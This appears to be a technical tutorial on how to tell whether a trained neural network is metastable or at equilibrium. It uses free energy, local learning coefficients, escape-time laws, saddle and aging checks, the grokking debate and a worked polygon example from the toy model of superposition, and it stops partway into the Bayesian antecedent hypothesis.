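# How to tell whether a trained neural network is metastable or at equilibrium

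## What it means for a trained network to be metastable

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable parameters, and training searches for parameter values that make its errors on a set of examples small. People usually, and reasonably, stop training when the error stops falling, but a flat error curve does not guarantee that the solution is permanent. Longer training, more noise or a better search method might still move the network to a different solution. Physicists call such a temporary state metastable, and they call the long-run state the equilibrium. Water that stays liquid below its freezing point is a familiar example of a metastable state.

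In *Noise-Driven Escape from Metastable Phases explains Grokking in Deep Neural Networks*, Ersoy and Wiesner (2026) trained a linear network with 170 parameters on data with two features. They began with an L2 penalty (a loss term that grows with the squared size of the weights) strong enough to suppress one of the features, then lowered the penalty and continued training. The test error stayed flat for about 5,500 epochs (passes through the data), long enough for training to seem finished, and then dropped abruptly as the network learned the missing feature. Under the same settings, networks that started from random weights learned both features in about ten epochs.

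Ersoy and Wiesner interpret the plateau as metastability, but the test-error curve alone cannot establish that. A drop in test error means that the network moved to a solution that predicts better. Training, however, minimized a quantity that also included the penalty, and a solution that predicts better can still have a higher total. Calling the first solution metastable therefore requires a way to rank the two solutions.

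### Phases and their free energy

The usual ranking is Bayesian. The loss, L(w), measures how badly the network with parameters w fits the n training examples. Here it is the average negative log probability that the network gives to the right answer, which includes squared error as a special case. The prior, φ(w), is a probability distribution over parameters chosen before seeing any data. Bayes' rule combines the loss and the prior into the posterior, the distribution over parameters given the data, which is proportional to exp(−nL(w)) φ(w).

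A phase is a region of parameter space in which one kind of solution dominates. Its posterior weight is the total over the whole region, so a broad region of decent solutions can outweigh a narrow region around an excellent one. The free energy of a phase is minus the logarithm of its unnormalized posterior weight. The difference in free energy between two phases determines their posterior odds, so a phase whose free energy is lower by 5 has e⁵, or about 150, times as much weight.

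Computing these totals for a real network is hopeless, but an approximation exists. It comes from singular learning theory, the branch of Bayesian statistics that Sumio Watanabe developed for models in which many parameter settings give the same function. Chen, Lau and colleagues (2023), in *Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition*, use it in this form for a single phase:

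F ≈ nL + λ log n + c

The first term measures misfit and grows in proportion to the number of examples. L is now the lowest loss in the phase. The second term is a complexity penalty, which grows much more slowly. The constant c includes everything else, such as the share of the prior that falls in the region. λ is the local learning coefficient, or LLC.

Lau, Furman and colleagues (2023), in *The Local Learning Coefficient*, define it by volume. Take a solution at the bottom of a basin and ask how much of the surrounding parameter space has a loss within a small tolerance ε of the minimum. As ε shrinks, so does that volume, and it shrinks like ε raised to some power (up to a slowly varying logarithmic factor). The power is the LLC. They give two examples with two parameters each:

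- For the loss w₁² + w₂², the points within tolerance ε form a disc of area πε, so the LLC is 1.
- For the loss w₁²w₂⁴, the area shrinks like ε^(1/4), so the LLC is 1/4.

Tightening the tolerance ten-thousandfold shrinks the first area by a factor of ten thousand, but the second only by a factor of ten. The second basin is more degenerate, meaning that the parameters can move a long way in some directions with almost no increase in the loss. Daniel Murfet, one of the mathematicians who brought the theory to deep learning, gives a rule for simple cases in the AXRP interview *Singular Learning Theory with Daniel Murfet*. If the loss near a solution looks like a sum of squares, the LLC is half the number of squares. With ten parameters and eight squares, the LLC is 4, whereas a solution pinned down in all ten directions would have an LLC of 5.

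The volume exponent λ multiplies log n because the range of losses that contribute much to the phase's weight shrinks as 1/n. With n examples, the factor exp(−nL(w)) is tiny wherever the loss exceeds its minimum by much more than 1/n. The weight is therefore roughly the volume of parameters whose loss is within 1/n of the minimum, which is proportional to (1/n)^λ. The negative logarithm of this volume gives the term λ log n.

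Suppose phase A has loss 0.10 and LLC 5, phase B has loss 0.08 and LLC 10, and their constants are equal. The free energy of A minus that of B is then 0.02n − 5 log n, so the loss term favors B and the LLC term favors A.

| Examples (n) | Extra misfit of A | Extra complexity of B | Preferred phase | Odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 20.0 | 34.5 | A | about 2 million to 1 |
| 1,885 | 37.7 | 37.7 | neither | even |
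| 3,000 | 60.0 | 40.0 | B | about 470 million to 1 |

As the number of examples n grows, the posterior switches sharply from the simpler phase to the more accurate one. This is a first-order phase transition, like freezing. The formula holds for large n. At finite n, the constants can shift the switching point or even change which phase is favored when the two are close, so one has to check each case. In a toy network whose solutions form polygons, Chen and colleagues sampled the posterior and found a switch about where the formula predicted.

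The drop in a training curve is a different transition, because n counts examples and stays fixed while a network trains. *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* (Cullen, Estan-Ruiz and colleagues, 2026) studies grokking, a late and abrupt improvement on test data long after the network has fitted its training data. The paper separates the statistical question of which basin has the lower free energy from the dynamical question of when training moves from one basin to the other. The free energy formula applies only to the first question.

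### Barriers and escape times

In physics, *Rigorous Treatment of Metastable States in the van der Waals-Maxwell Theory* (Penrose and Lebowitz, 1971) defines a metastable state by three properties: only one phase is present, a system that starts in the state is likely to take a long time to leave, and once it has left, it is unlikely to return. To calculate with such a state, Penrose and Lebowitz restrict the equilibrium distribution to a chosen region R, so that probabilities are proportional to their equilibrium values inside R and zero outside. Capocaccia and colleagues use the same construction, but replace the condition about returning with a requirement that R have negligible total probability at full equilibrium.

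This carries over to networks with almost no change. A phase is metastable if a network inside it behaves like a sample from the posterior restricted to that phase, stays there for a long time, and would hardly ever be there if it could move freely between phases. With 3,000 examples, phase A above easily meets the last condition. Whether a network would stay in A depends on what lies between A and B.

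Usually what lies between is a barrier. Any path from one basin to another has a highest point, and some path has the lowest highest point, as a road over a mountain range goes through the lowest pass. The barrier is the climb from the starting basin to that pass. Berglund (2011), in *Kramers' law*, reviews the mathematics for a particle that slides downhill while random kicks push it about. When the noise is weak, the mean time to cross obeys the Kramers-Arrhenius law:

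ln(escape time) = constant + barrier / temperature

Temperature here means the strength of the kicks. Escape can be thought of as a series of attempts, each succeeding with probability about exp(−barrier/temperature), so the average number of attempts needed is about exp(barrier/temperature). Because each attempt is independent of the earlier ones, the waiting times follow an exponential distribution in the limit of weak noise, and a network that has been in its phase for a long time is no closer to leaving than it was at the start.

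The constant depends on the shape of the landscape. Berglund's formula for several dimensions gives a shorter escape time for a broad pass than for a narrow one of the same height. This effect can be large in a network with thousands of parameters or more, so people often speak of a free-energy barrier, which accounts for the width of the pass as well as its height.

Suppose every route out of phase A climbs at least 0.01 above A's loss. The posterior multiplies the loss by n, so with 3,000 examples the barrier is 30 in units of the temperature, and the escape time grows by a factor of e³⁰, about ten trillion. Sampling at a lower inverse temperature β, which also multiplies the loss in the exponent, lowers the barrier. At β = 1/3 the barrier falls to 10 and the factor to about 22,000, which a computer can manage. But 3,000 examples at β = 1/3 give the loss the same weight as 1,000 examples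 at β = 1, and at that weight the table gives A as the preferred phase, so the added noise that makes escape feasible also puts a metastable network in A at equilibrium.

Ordinary training has its own noise, because stochastic gradient descent (SGD) estimates each step from a small random batch of examples. Ersoy and Wiesner treat the learning rate divided by the batch size as proportional to a temperature, and the escape times they measured fit the law well. But the law is an idealization when applied to SGD in general. *Deep Learning Theory through the Lens of Statistical Physics* (2026), a review, derives it for noise that is equally strong in all directions. SGD's noise is stronger in some directions than in others, so SGD leaves sharp minima much faster than wide valleys of equal depth.

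Some plateaus have no barrier and are only slow stretches of a downhill path. They delay the network as much as a barrier does, but the Kramers-Arrhenius law does not describe them.

### Two meanings of equilibrium

So far we have taken the equilibrium distribution to be the posterior. But people almost always train large networks with SGD or a variant of it, not by sampling from the posterior. If SGD ran forever at a fixed learning rate, it would settle into its own long-run distribution. A network can be at equilibrium with respect to one of these distributions and metastable with respect to the other.

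*Stochastic Gradient Descent as Approximate Bayesian Inference* (2017) gives learning-rate settings at which the long-run distribution of SGD comes close to the posterior. In *Almost Bayesian*, Hennick and De Baerdemacker (2025) model late training as diffusion through a porous material. They conclude that, for reasonable settings, the local steady state of SGD is in effect a posterior at a changed temperature, with a correction for which places SGD can reach. Both results are local, and the 2017 analysis assumes a random process in a single bowl-shaped basin. Agreement inside one basin supports using posterior tools to describe the solution a network is in, but it leaves open how SGD divides its time between basins, which metastability depends on.

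The opposing results vary in how much they prove. *Noise Balance and Stationary Distribution of Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2023) gives an exactly solvable model in which the long-run distribution of SGD collapses onto a one-dimensional set, while the posterior spreads over the whole space. A standard measure of the distance between the two is then infinite. This doesn't show that they rank the phases differently, because any distribution confined to a thin set gives an infinite value.

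In *What is the long-run distribution of stochastic gradient descent?* (2024), Azizian, Iutzeler and colleagues prove that, in the long run, SGD divides its time among regions roughly as a physical system at a fixed temperature would, with the learning rate as the temperature. The energy in their formula depends on the statistics of the noise as well as on the loss. SGD therefore spends the most time near the lowest energy, which need not be where the training loss is lowest. Their theorems assume some noise in every direction at every point. A network with more parameters than training examples violates that assumption, because batch noise is a combination of the examples' gradients and cannot span more directions than there are examples.

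*Implicit bias of SGD in L2-regularized linear DNNs* (Wang and Jacot, 2023) studies deep linear networks that fill in the missing entries of a matrix. The solutions differ in rank, which is roughly the number of independent features in use. Wang and Jacot prove that, for a small enough penalty and learning rate, SGD has some chance of jumping from a higher-rank solution to a lower-rank one but no chance of jumping back, whatever their losses. Posterior sampling with Gaussian noise would jump in both directions, and free energy would determine how long it spent near each solution. A rank-two solution could therefore be the equilibrium phase of the posterior but only temporary under SGD. They also note that the wait for a jump can be extremely long, and their proof requires SGD to draw examples with replacement, which most training code does not do.

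The one-way rule seems at odds with the opening case, where a linear network under an L2 penalty went from rank one up to rank two. The two results do not formally contradict each other, since the theorem covers a different task and only sufficiently small settings. But they suggest checking any claim about which solutions SGD tends to reach before applying it to another setup.

The posterior can also switch phases when SGD does not. Chen and colleagues found one such switch in their toy network that they never saw in training, and they suggest that a high barrier or the distance between the phases may keep SGD from making it. Murfet says in the AXRP interview that applying results about Bayesian learning to SGD has no rigorous justification yet, and he treats the connection as a guess to test by experiment.

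A usable diagnosis of metastability therefore has to specify the distribution (the posterior, or the long-run distribution of a particular version of SGD), the temperature, the rival solution that is supposed to be better, and the time horizon. Changing the temperature can change the diagnosis, as it did for phase A between β = 1 and β = 1/3. The time horizon matters too, since a plateau of 5,500 epochs is effectively permanent in a 1,000-epoch run but only a delay in a 50,000-epoch run.

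### Why a metastable network looks settled

Penrose and Lebowitz remark that a metastable state, while it lasts, appears stationary in the same way a stable one does. Its properties are reproducible, and they depend on the temperature and other settings just as equilibrium properties do. A metastable network likewise has a steady loss, weights that are steady apart from some jitter, and repeated measurements that agree, so observing these is not evidence against metastability.

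No measurement confined to a region R around a trained network can show whether the network is metastable or at equilibrium, however sensitive the measurement is. Suppose two loss landscapes are identical inside R, but R contains the best solution in the first, while the second has a much deeper basin far away. A network in R is then at equilibrium in the first landscape and metastable in the second. The posterior restricted to R is the same in both, because it depends only on the loss and the prior inside R. Given the same random draws, every training step the network takes while it remains in R is also the same. Measurements of curvature, the LLC or the loss under small disturbances must therefore give the same results in both landscapes if they stay inside R.

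People who use Markov chain Monte Carlo, the standard family of methods for sampling from a complicated distribution, call this problem pseudo-convergence. The sampler seems to have settled when it has explored only one part of the space. According to the introductory chapter of the *Handbook of Markov Chain Monte Carlo*, the theorems behind the usual diagnostics guarantee that a converged sampler will probably pass, but not that a pseudo-converged one will probably fail. The chapter adds that someone who knows only a sampler's output "can always be fooled by pseudo-convergence".

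A test for metastability therefore needs information from outside the phase. One can find a rival solution and compare free energies, or try to dislodge the network by waiting longer or adding noise. A rival with lower free energy shows that the current solution is not the equilibrium one at the stated temperature, but it doesn't show how long escape would take. A failed attempt to dislodge the network is weaker evidence, because a network at equilibrium would also stay where it is. It suggests that escape at that noise level takes longer than the attempt lasted.

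## Checking that the network has settled before asking about barriers

Barriers are relevant only once a network has settled in a basin, and a flat loss curve does not show that it has. The loss can also stop falling because the network is near a saddle, because it is drifting along a nearly flat valley, or because the learning rate has decayed so far that the weights barely change. Any of these can be mistaken for a metastable minimum, even though there may be no barrier holding the network in place.

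| Cause of the flat curve | Check | Result that points to it |
|---|---|---|
| Decayed learning rate | Restore an earlier learning rate and measure how far the weights move | The weights travel, and the loss ends lower after a second decay |
| Saddle | Find the most negative eigenvalue of the Hessian | It is negative enough for the network to leave within a realistic run |
| Nearly flat valley | Plot the loss against the logarithm of training time | The loss still falls with each tenfold increase in time |
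| Minimum | Compute the gradient norm on the full data | It is close to zero, and the other three checks find nothing |

A minimum that passes every check may be metastable or at equilibrium, since these checks look only at the current basin.

### A learning rate that has decayed too far

Most training schedules lower the learning rate over time, so counting steps overstates how much training the network has had. *Glassy dynamics near the interpolation transition in deep recurrent networks* (Hertz and Tyrcha, 2024) instead measures training time as the sum of the learning rates of all the steps so far. Suppose the learning rate starts at 0.1 and falls tenfold every 10,000 steps. The first 10,000 steps add 1,000 to this sum, and all later steps together add only about 111, however long the run. By this measure, the network is just 11% further along after a million steps than it was after 10,000,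 and its loss curve will look flat on almost any landscape.

One way to check for this is to restore an earlier learning rate, continue training and record how far the weights move. The loss usually jumps at first because larger steps make the weights fluctuate more, so it is fairer to compare the old loss with the loss after decaying the learning rate again.

This check is misleading if the extra noise pushes the network over a barrier. Raising the batch size by the same factor as the learning rate avoids this by keeping the temperature of SGD roughly constant. That works only while the larger steps remain stable. On a quadratic loss, gradient descent diverges in any direction where the learning rate times the curvature exceeds 2.

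### A slope that remains

The gradient is the vector of slopes of the loss, and its norm is its length. The gradient should cover all the training examples and include any L2 penalty, because the gradients of single batches stay large even at a minimum. SGD also jitters around a minimum, so it helps to finish with some full-data gradient descent. After 7,000 epochs of SGD, Kerr Winter and Janssen (2024), in *Glassy dynamics in deep neural networks*, ran 50 epochs of full-data gradient descent at the original learning rate and 50 more at a tenth of it.

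Because no single threshold separates a small gradient from a large one, it helps to convert the gradient norm into an expected drop in loss. One step of gradient descent lowers the loss by about the learning rate times the squared gradient norm. With a learning rate of 0.1 and a norm of 0.01, that is 0.00001 per step, or 0.1 over 10,000 steps if the gradient stays the same size. With a norm of 0.0001, the loss would fall by only 0.00001 over the same 10,000 steps. The first network's loss is still falling, and its remaining gradient would also distort an estimate of its LLC.

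### Saddles and how long they hold a network

At a saddle, the gradient is zero, but the loss curves downward in at least one direction. Each eigenvalue of the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss, is the curvature along one direction. If an eigenvalue is negative, moving along that direction lowers the loss. The Lanczos method can estimate the most negative eigenvalue without building the whole matrix.

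Let x be the network's distance from the saddle along the downward direction, and let the curvature there be −a. The loss is then L₀ − ax²/2 and its slope is −ax. A gradient step with learning rate η moves the network from x to x + ηax, so each step multiplies the distance by 1 + ηa. After k steps a starting distance x₀ has grown to about x₀ exp(ηak). Measure distance in units in which the quadratic approximation breaks down at about 1. The network has left the saddle when x reaches 1, which gives

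k ≈ (1 / ηa) × log(1 / x₀)

If the learning rate is 0.01, the curvature is −0.05 and the starting distance is one millionth, then 1/(ηa) is 2,000, the logarithm is 13.8, and the exit takes about 27,600 steps. After 20,000 steps the loss has fallen by only 0.000012. By the end it has fallen by 0.025, nearly all of it in the last few thousand steps, so the training curve looks just like a long wait followed by a sudden escape.

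Changing the noise level helps distinguish a saddle from a barrier. Halving the batch size doubles the temperature and makes the typical jitter about 1.4 times larger. If jitter sets the starting distance from the saddle, this shortens the exit by about 700 of the 27,600 steps. For a barrier of 30 in units of the original temperature, doubling the temperature would reduce the ratio to 15 and make escape about 3 million times faster. Exit times from a saddle also vary much less across repeats, relative to their average, than escape times over a barrier.

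The formula also helps decide which negative eigenvalues matter. At a learning rate of 0.01, an eigenvalue of −0.000001 gives 1/(ηa) = 100 million steps, which is too long to explain the end of a plateau in any ordinary run.

Some saddles have no negative Hessian eigenvalue. In a linear network with three layers and one weight per layer, the output depends on the product of the three weights. When all three are zero, every first and second derivative of the squared error is zero, but the loss falls if the weights grow together. With a target of 1, a learning rate of 0.01 and all the weights starting at 0.001, training takes about 100,000 steps to leave this saddle, compared with about 700 for a saddle with curvature −1. Adding an L2 penalty makes the same point a true minimum, so the Hessian, like the gradient, has to include the penalty.

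### Slow drift along a valley

In a gently sloping valley, the loss can keep falling even though the gradient is small and there is no negative curvature. Suppose the loss falls by 0.01 with every tenfold increase in training time. Over the last 10,000 of 100,000 steps it falls by less than 0.0005, which batch noise can easily hide. Plotted against the logarithm of training time, the same decline is a straight line. If the learning rate varied, the time at each step should be the sum of the learning rates up to that step.

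Hertz and Tyrcha trained networks to continue Bach chorales and ran some of them long enough to fit a curve to the falling loss. In a two-layer network too small to fit its data, the loss approached a floor of about 0.13, and the excess above that floor shrank as time to the power −0.52. At that rate, halving the excess requires almost quadrupling the total training time, and running 10% longer would barely change the loss.

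An extrapolated final loss is only a rough guide, because it comes from a fit to a single run and slightly different values fit equally well. A plot of the loss against log time can't replace the Hessian check, because the loss also looks flat near a saddle until the network leaves it.

### Glassy relaxation and aging

A liquid that cools too quickly to crystallize becomes a glass, whose disordered molecules keep rearranging ever more slowly. Physicists call this aging. The time until the next appreciable change grows with the age of the glass, so there is no typical escape time and no single barrier accounts for the delay.

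A network's loss may not reveal aging, but its weights can. Save the weights at several times t, and measure the average squared distance that they move in the next s steps:

Δ(t, t + s) = average over all weights of (w(t + s) − w(t))²

When Δ is plotted against s, with one curve for each t, the curves coincide in a steady state because only the elapsed time s matters. In an aging network, the curves for later t rise more slowly. In the simplest kind of aging, Δ depends only on the ratio s/t, so a change that takes 1,000 steps at age 10,000 takes 10,000 steps at age 100,000. Coinciding curves level off if the network is jittering inside one bowl-shaped basin, and keep rising in proportion to s if it is wandering freely over a flat floor.

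Baity-Jesi, Sagun and colleagues (2018), in *Comparing Dynamics*, applied this measurement to four image classifiers, including a small convolutional network with about 60,000 weights and an 18-layer network with about 20 million. They kept the learning rate constant. While the loss was falling, roughly linearly in log time, the networks aged. Once the training loss was near zero, the networks were diffusing near the bottom of the landscape, and the curves for different t largely coincided when the researchers divided each by the strength of the gradient noise at time t. They could not train the 18-layer network long enough to see the curves coincide cleanly.

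Baity-Jesi and colleagues attribute the slowdown to a growing number of flat directions and see no sign of barrier crossing. Their best evidence comes from a very wide network with one hidden layer. It aged in the same way, although earlier theoretical work suggests that such networks have no barriers. When they cut its hidden layer from 10,000 units to 10, the loss stayed well above zero and the displacement curves resembled those of a real glass.

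Dividing by the noise strength matters because gradient noise shrinks as the fit improves, so weights move less at later times even without aging. A decaying learning rate has the same effect, so the learning rate should stay constant during the measurement.

Kerr Winter and Janssen kept the noise strength constant by training with Langevin dynamics, which adds Gaussian noise to gradient descent. They studied about 10,000 networks, most of them trained to classify handwritten digits as even or odd. At low temperatures, networks aged if they were too small for the data or had an L2 penalty, but large networks without a penalty did not. Even the aging networks lacked the defining feature of a glass, a relaxation time that diverges at some temperature above zero. The study covered ages from only 20,000 to 150,000 steps, which is too narrow a range to establish an aging law. Hertz and Tyrcha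 did find such a law in their undersized networks, where displacement depended only on s/t.

A network can look settled on average while part of it is still aging. Huang, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Liquid and solid layers in a thermal deep learning machine*, simulated a ten-layer network in which both the weights and the neuron states fluctuate at a low temperature. Averages over the whole network stopped depending on its age after about 10,000 time units. The middle layers had settled by then, but the layers near the input and output were still out of equilibrium. Their network differs a lot from an ordinary one, but computing Δ separately for each layer is still worthwhile because it takes almost no extra compute.

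### The dispute over grokking

Researchers disagree about whether the plateau before grokking involves a barrier or slow relaxation without one.

Rubin, Seroussi and Ringel (2023), in *Grokking as a First Order Phase Transition in Two Layer Networks*, argue for a first-order transition. They study how the equilibrium distribution of the weights changes with noise, the number of examples or the width of the network, rather than with training time. In one model, a network with a single hidden layer learns a target that is mostly linear with a smaller cubic part. The smallest version has 700 hidden units and is trained on 3,000 examples. For each hidden unit, they measure the overlap between its weights and the direction that determines the target.

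At high noise, every unit's overlap fluctuates around zero. Below a critical noise level, the theory predicts new minima with overlaps near 1 and −1. Some units occupy these minima while others stay near zero, a mixed state like droplets coexisting with vapor. Rubin and colleagues trained an ensemble of 200 networks with Langevin dynamics, long enough to equilibrate, and found that the networks began to learn the cubic part at a noise variance of about 0.18. The change was sharper in larger versions. For addition modulo 401, where numbers wrap around after 400, they solved the theory's equations numerically instead of training networks. The mixed state ran from a noise variance of 0.227 down to 0.175, and the error fell by 30% over that range.

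In *Is Grokking a Computational Glass Relaxation?*, Zhang, Shang and colleagues (2025) trained a one-layer transformer on arithmetic modulo 67. They estimated the entropy, the logarithm of the volume of parameter settings, at each combination of training loss and test accuracy. Their sampler avoids combinations it has already visited often, so it reaches solutions that ordinary training misses. A barrier should appear as a dip in entropy between the memorizing and the generalizing solutions. On the two tasks that the network grokked, x + y and x² + y, they found no dip, and the training loss did not have to rise between the two kinds of solution. The test accuracy with the highest entropy also changed continuously with the training loss, whereas a first-order transition would make it jump.

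Zhang and colleagues conclude that the memorizing network relaxes like a glass and is neither at equilibrium nor metastable. As evidence, they report that grokking largely disappeared when they held the weight norm at 30, and that training then stayed close to the equilibrium curve. An optimizer based on their sampler generalized after about 2,000 steps without the usual delay.

Finding no dip is weaker evidence than finding no barrier, because two separate basins with the same training loss and test accuracy share one entry in the entropy map, and a barrier between them need not produce a dip. Continuity at a single size is also weak evidence, because finite systems round off the jumps of first-order transitions. The glass comparison remains a hypothesis, since Zhang and colleagues leave direct measurements of glassy behavior to future work.

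Rubin and colleagues show that the equilibrium distribution changes, but they did not time any network's escape from a memorizing solution. Zhang and colleagues say that their results overturn the earlier claim, but they suggest that differences in architecture and data explain the disagreement, so both groups could be right about their own networks.

Bi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Grokking as a Falsifiable Finite-Size Transition*, tested the question on modular addition by varying the modulus, with 50 random seeds per condition. They measured how strongly the variation in the hidden activations concentrates in a few directions. As the modulus grew, the transition between the two regimes sharpened, and the data strongly disfavored a simple model of a smooth crossover. A statistical sign of a first-order transition appeared only at the two largest moduli, 307 and 397, far above the 67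 that Zhang and colleagues used. But the results across seeds formed a single peak, whereas coexisting phases should produce two, so Bi and colleagues leave the type of transition open. Their runs also stopped at 40,000 steps, so some of the measured boundary may reflect slow training.

The next step for a network on such a plateau depends on which of the two accounts applies. If Rubin and colleagues are right, there may be a rival phase whose free energy is worth comparing, and a barrier that makes the escape time very sensitive to noise. If Zhang and colleagues are right, there is no barrier height to estimate, longer training or a better sampler should be enough, and the displacement curves should show aging. Ersoy and Wiesner offer hysteresis as a third account. The network's own displacement curves are better evidence than these results from other architectures.

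### Fast equilibrium in networks with normalization layers

Normalization layers rescale the signals inside a network, so multiplying the weights that feed into them by a constant leaves the output unchanged. However, doubling those weights halves their gradient and divides the curvature by four. A small gradient may therefore be due to large weights rather than to the network having settled. Rescaling the weights to a fixed length before measuring gradients, curvature or displacement removes this problem.

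Normalization also allows a mathematical result about how fast SGD settles. Under the fast equilibrium conjecture, the probability distribution of the network's output for any input should stabilize after a number of steps proportional to 1/(learning rate × L2 strength). With a learning rate of 0.1 and an L2 strength of 0.0005, that is 20,000 steps multiplied by an unknown constant. Older estimates put the time to reach the global equilibrium as exponentially long.

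In *Fast Equilibrium of SGD in Generic Situations*, Li, Wang and Wang (2024) proved a version of the conjecture for a continuous-time approximation of SGD, in the limit where the learning rate times the L2 strength goes to zero. They assume that the minima form smooth surfaces and that batch noise pushes the network in every direction along them. They show that, for nearly all starting points, the distribution of the weights approaches a fixed distribution on the floor of the basin where training started. The distribution of outputs then settles too, although the weights of any single network keep moving.

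This equilibrium is local and temporary. Li and colleagues show that the network is very likely to stay in its starting basin for an exponentially long time, and the global equilibrium can differ from the local one. A normalized network can therefore reach a steady state quickly and still be metastable.

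## Comparing the free energy of the trained solution with that of a rival

A network that has settled in a minimum is metastable only if some other solution has lower free energy, so the next test requires a rival. Call the trained solution A and the rival B. The free energy gap is

ΔF = nΔL + Δλ log n + Δc

where each Δ is B's value minus A's. A negative gap favors the rival. The unit is the nat, which goes with natural logarithms, so a gap of x nats means odds of eˣ to 1. The calculation has five steps:

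1. Choose a specific rival for the same architecture and data, such as the endpoint of another training run or a solution built by hand.
2. Measure both losses on the same n training examples.
3. Find the LLC of each solution, from theory if possible and otherwise by estimation.
4. Work out as much of the constant term as possible, starting with the prior.
5. Insert the actual n, and compare the gap with its likely error.

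An L2 penalty acts like a Gaussian prior, so it belongs in either the loss or the constant, not both. The checks for saddles have to come before the comparison because, as Levine (2026) points out in *Math for AI safety*, the LLC is defined at a local minimum and extending it to saddles is an open problem.

### Polygons in the toy model of superposition

The toy model of superposition is a good place to try this, because theory gives the losses and LLCs of its main solutions. Elhage and colleagues introduced the model in 2022 to study superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has dimensions. Chen and colleagues analyze a version with six features and two hidden dimensions. Each input is a list of six numbers, one for each feature. Only one of them is nonzero, and it is equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1. The network compresses the list to two numbers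 and then tries to reconstruct all six:

output = ReLU(WᵀWx + b)

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. For each feature, the matrix W has a column of two numbers and b has one bias, which makes 18 parameters in total. We can draw each column of W as an arrow in the plane. The loss is the squared distance between the input and the output, averaged over inputs.

Six arrows in a plane cannot all be at right angles to each other, so the features interfere. In one solution the arrows point to the corners of a regular hexagon, each with length 1.32 and bias −0.62. When a feature has the value 1, its own output is 1.74 − 0.62 = 1.13, close to the correct value. Each neighboring arrow is 60 degrees away, so its output is 0.87 − 0.62 = 0.25 when it should be zero. The negative bias removes most of the interference, but it also sets a feature's output to zero whenever its true value is below about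 0.35.

Three of the model's solutions are important here:

- The 6-gon is the hexagon just described.
- The 5-gon arranges five arrows in a pentagon and ignores the sixth feature, for which its output is always zero.
- The 5+-gon has the same pentagon, but its sixth bias is 1/12. Its output for the sixth feature is therefore always 1/12, which is that feature's average value.

| Solution | Loss | LLC | Constant from the prior |
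|---|---|---|---|
| 5-gon | 0.06874 | 7 | 3.62 |
| 5+-gon | 0.06180 | 8.5 | 3.63 |
| 6-gon | 0.04819 | 8.5 | 6.38 |

For these three solutions, the LLC is half the number of directions in which the loss rises. Rotating the whole 6-gon leaves the loss unchanged, but the other 17 directions raise it, so the LLC is 8.5. In the 5-gon, the sixth arrow and sixth bias can also vary within limits without changing the loss. This removes three more directions, leaving 14, so the LLC is 7. The 5+-gon lacks this freedom because its sixth bias must be exactly 1/12 and its sixth arrow must be zero.

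The constants come from a standard normal prior on each parameter, which adds half the sum of the squared parameters to the free energy. This term is larger for the 6-gon because it has longer arrows and larger biases.

### From the 5-gon to the 6-gon

Suppose that training has ended in a 5-gon and that the rival is the 6-gon. The loss changes by −0.02055, the LLC by +1.5 and the constant by +2.75. With 1,000 training examples, the gap is

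ΔF = −20.55 + 10.36 + 2.75 = −7.4 nats

so the formula favors the 6-gon by about 1,700 to 1.

The critical sample size, the n at which the gap is zero, is 601 here, or 445 without the constant. With fewer examples than that, the formula gives the 5-gon the lower free energy even though the 6-gon fits better. Similarly, Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues (2026) argue in *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* that a trained agent that falls short of the best policy may be in a simpler solution that is optimal in the Bayesian sense for the amount of data. A network is therefore not necessarily metastable just because a rival solution fits better.

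The loss has to be on the same scale as in the posterior. Chen and colleagues include a factor of 1/2 in front of the squared error in their likelihood but omit it from their free energy calculations. The numbers above and below also omit it. With the factor included, the formula would give a critical sample size near 1,320.

Chen and colleagues sampled the posterior with the No-U-Turn Sampler (NUTS), a Markov chain Monte Carlo method that uses gradients to make long moves. For each n, they generated ten datasets and ran six chains on each from random starting points. Each chain ran for 5,000 iterations after a 500-iteration warm-up, and they kept every tenth sample, which left 3,000 per dataset. They classified each sample by the number of corners of the shape around its arrows and by the number of positive biases. The most common shape switched from the 5-gon to the 6-gon between n = 600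 and n = 700.

At n = 1,000 the 6-gon was clearly dominant, but probably by less than the formula implies. Odds of 1,700 to 1 would mean only about two 5-gons in 3,000 samples. But Chen and colleagues describe a separate minor cluster of 5-gons in one run, and every chain they show at n = 1,000 visited less favored phases.

The sampler itself became metastable at larger n. At n = 4,000, the formula gives the 6-gon a free energy about 52 nats lower than the 5+-gon's. Yet in the run that Chen and colleagues show, most chains started in the 5+-gon phase and rarely escaped, so the share of 6-gons depended mainly on how many chains had started in the 6-gon phase. Sampling can therefore confirm a free energy comparison only where chains cross between the phases.

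### The moves that SGD makes

Chen and colleagues also trained the model with SGD on 1,000 examples, using batches of 20 and a learning rate of 0.005. They started 30 runs, each with a different random seed, near a 4-gon and trained for 4,500 epochs. A 4-gon is a high-loss solution with four arrows at right angles. They chose this start to make transitions easier to observe, but fewer than ten runs had one. They started another 400 runs from posterior samples drawn at n = 100.

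Chen and colleagues saw several moves between 4-gons, from a 4-gon to the 5-gon, and from the 5-gon to the 5+-gon, but never from a 5-gon to a 6-gon. A 5-gon trained on 1,000 examples therefore looks metastable under the posterior, because the 6-gon has lower free energy but the network doesn't reach it. They caution that the move to a 6-gon may occur with a low probability per step.

The move from the 5-gon to the 5+-gon is more surprising. It changes the loss by −0.00694 and the LLC by +1.5, and it barely changes the constant. At n = 1,000 the gap is

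ΔF = −6.94 + 10.36 + 0.00 = +3.4 nats

so the formula disfavors the move by about 31 to 1. The sampled posterior agrees on the order. At n = 1,000 the 6-gon was the most common shape, followed by the 5-gon and then the 5+-gon.

SGD moves this way because the path has no loss barrier. While the sixth bias is negative and the sixth arrow is zero, the output for the sixth feature is zero, so raising the bias toward zero doesn't change the loss. Once the bias is positive, the loss falls steadily until the bias reaches 1/12. The 5-gon is favored in the posterior because of the size of its flat region, but SGD can drift out of it. From the 5+-gon, by contrast, lengthening the sixth arrow slightly raises the loss, so the network is now in a true minimum. Its gap to the 6-gon has also widened, from 7.4 to 10.9 nats.

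A network that leaves its solution may therefore be moving away from the phase that the posterior favors. The escape shows that the old solution was temporary under SGD, but not that the new one has lower free energy.

### The Bayesian antecedent hypothesis

In a Bayesian transition, the less probable of two phases under the posterior becomes the more probable one as the sample size n grows. Chen and colleagues propose the Bayesian antecedent hypothesis, which states that whenever training moves a network from one phase to another, there is also a Bayesian transition from the first phase to the second.

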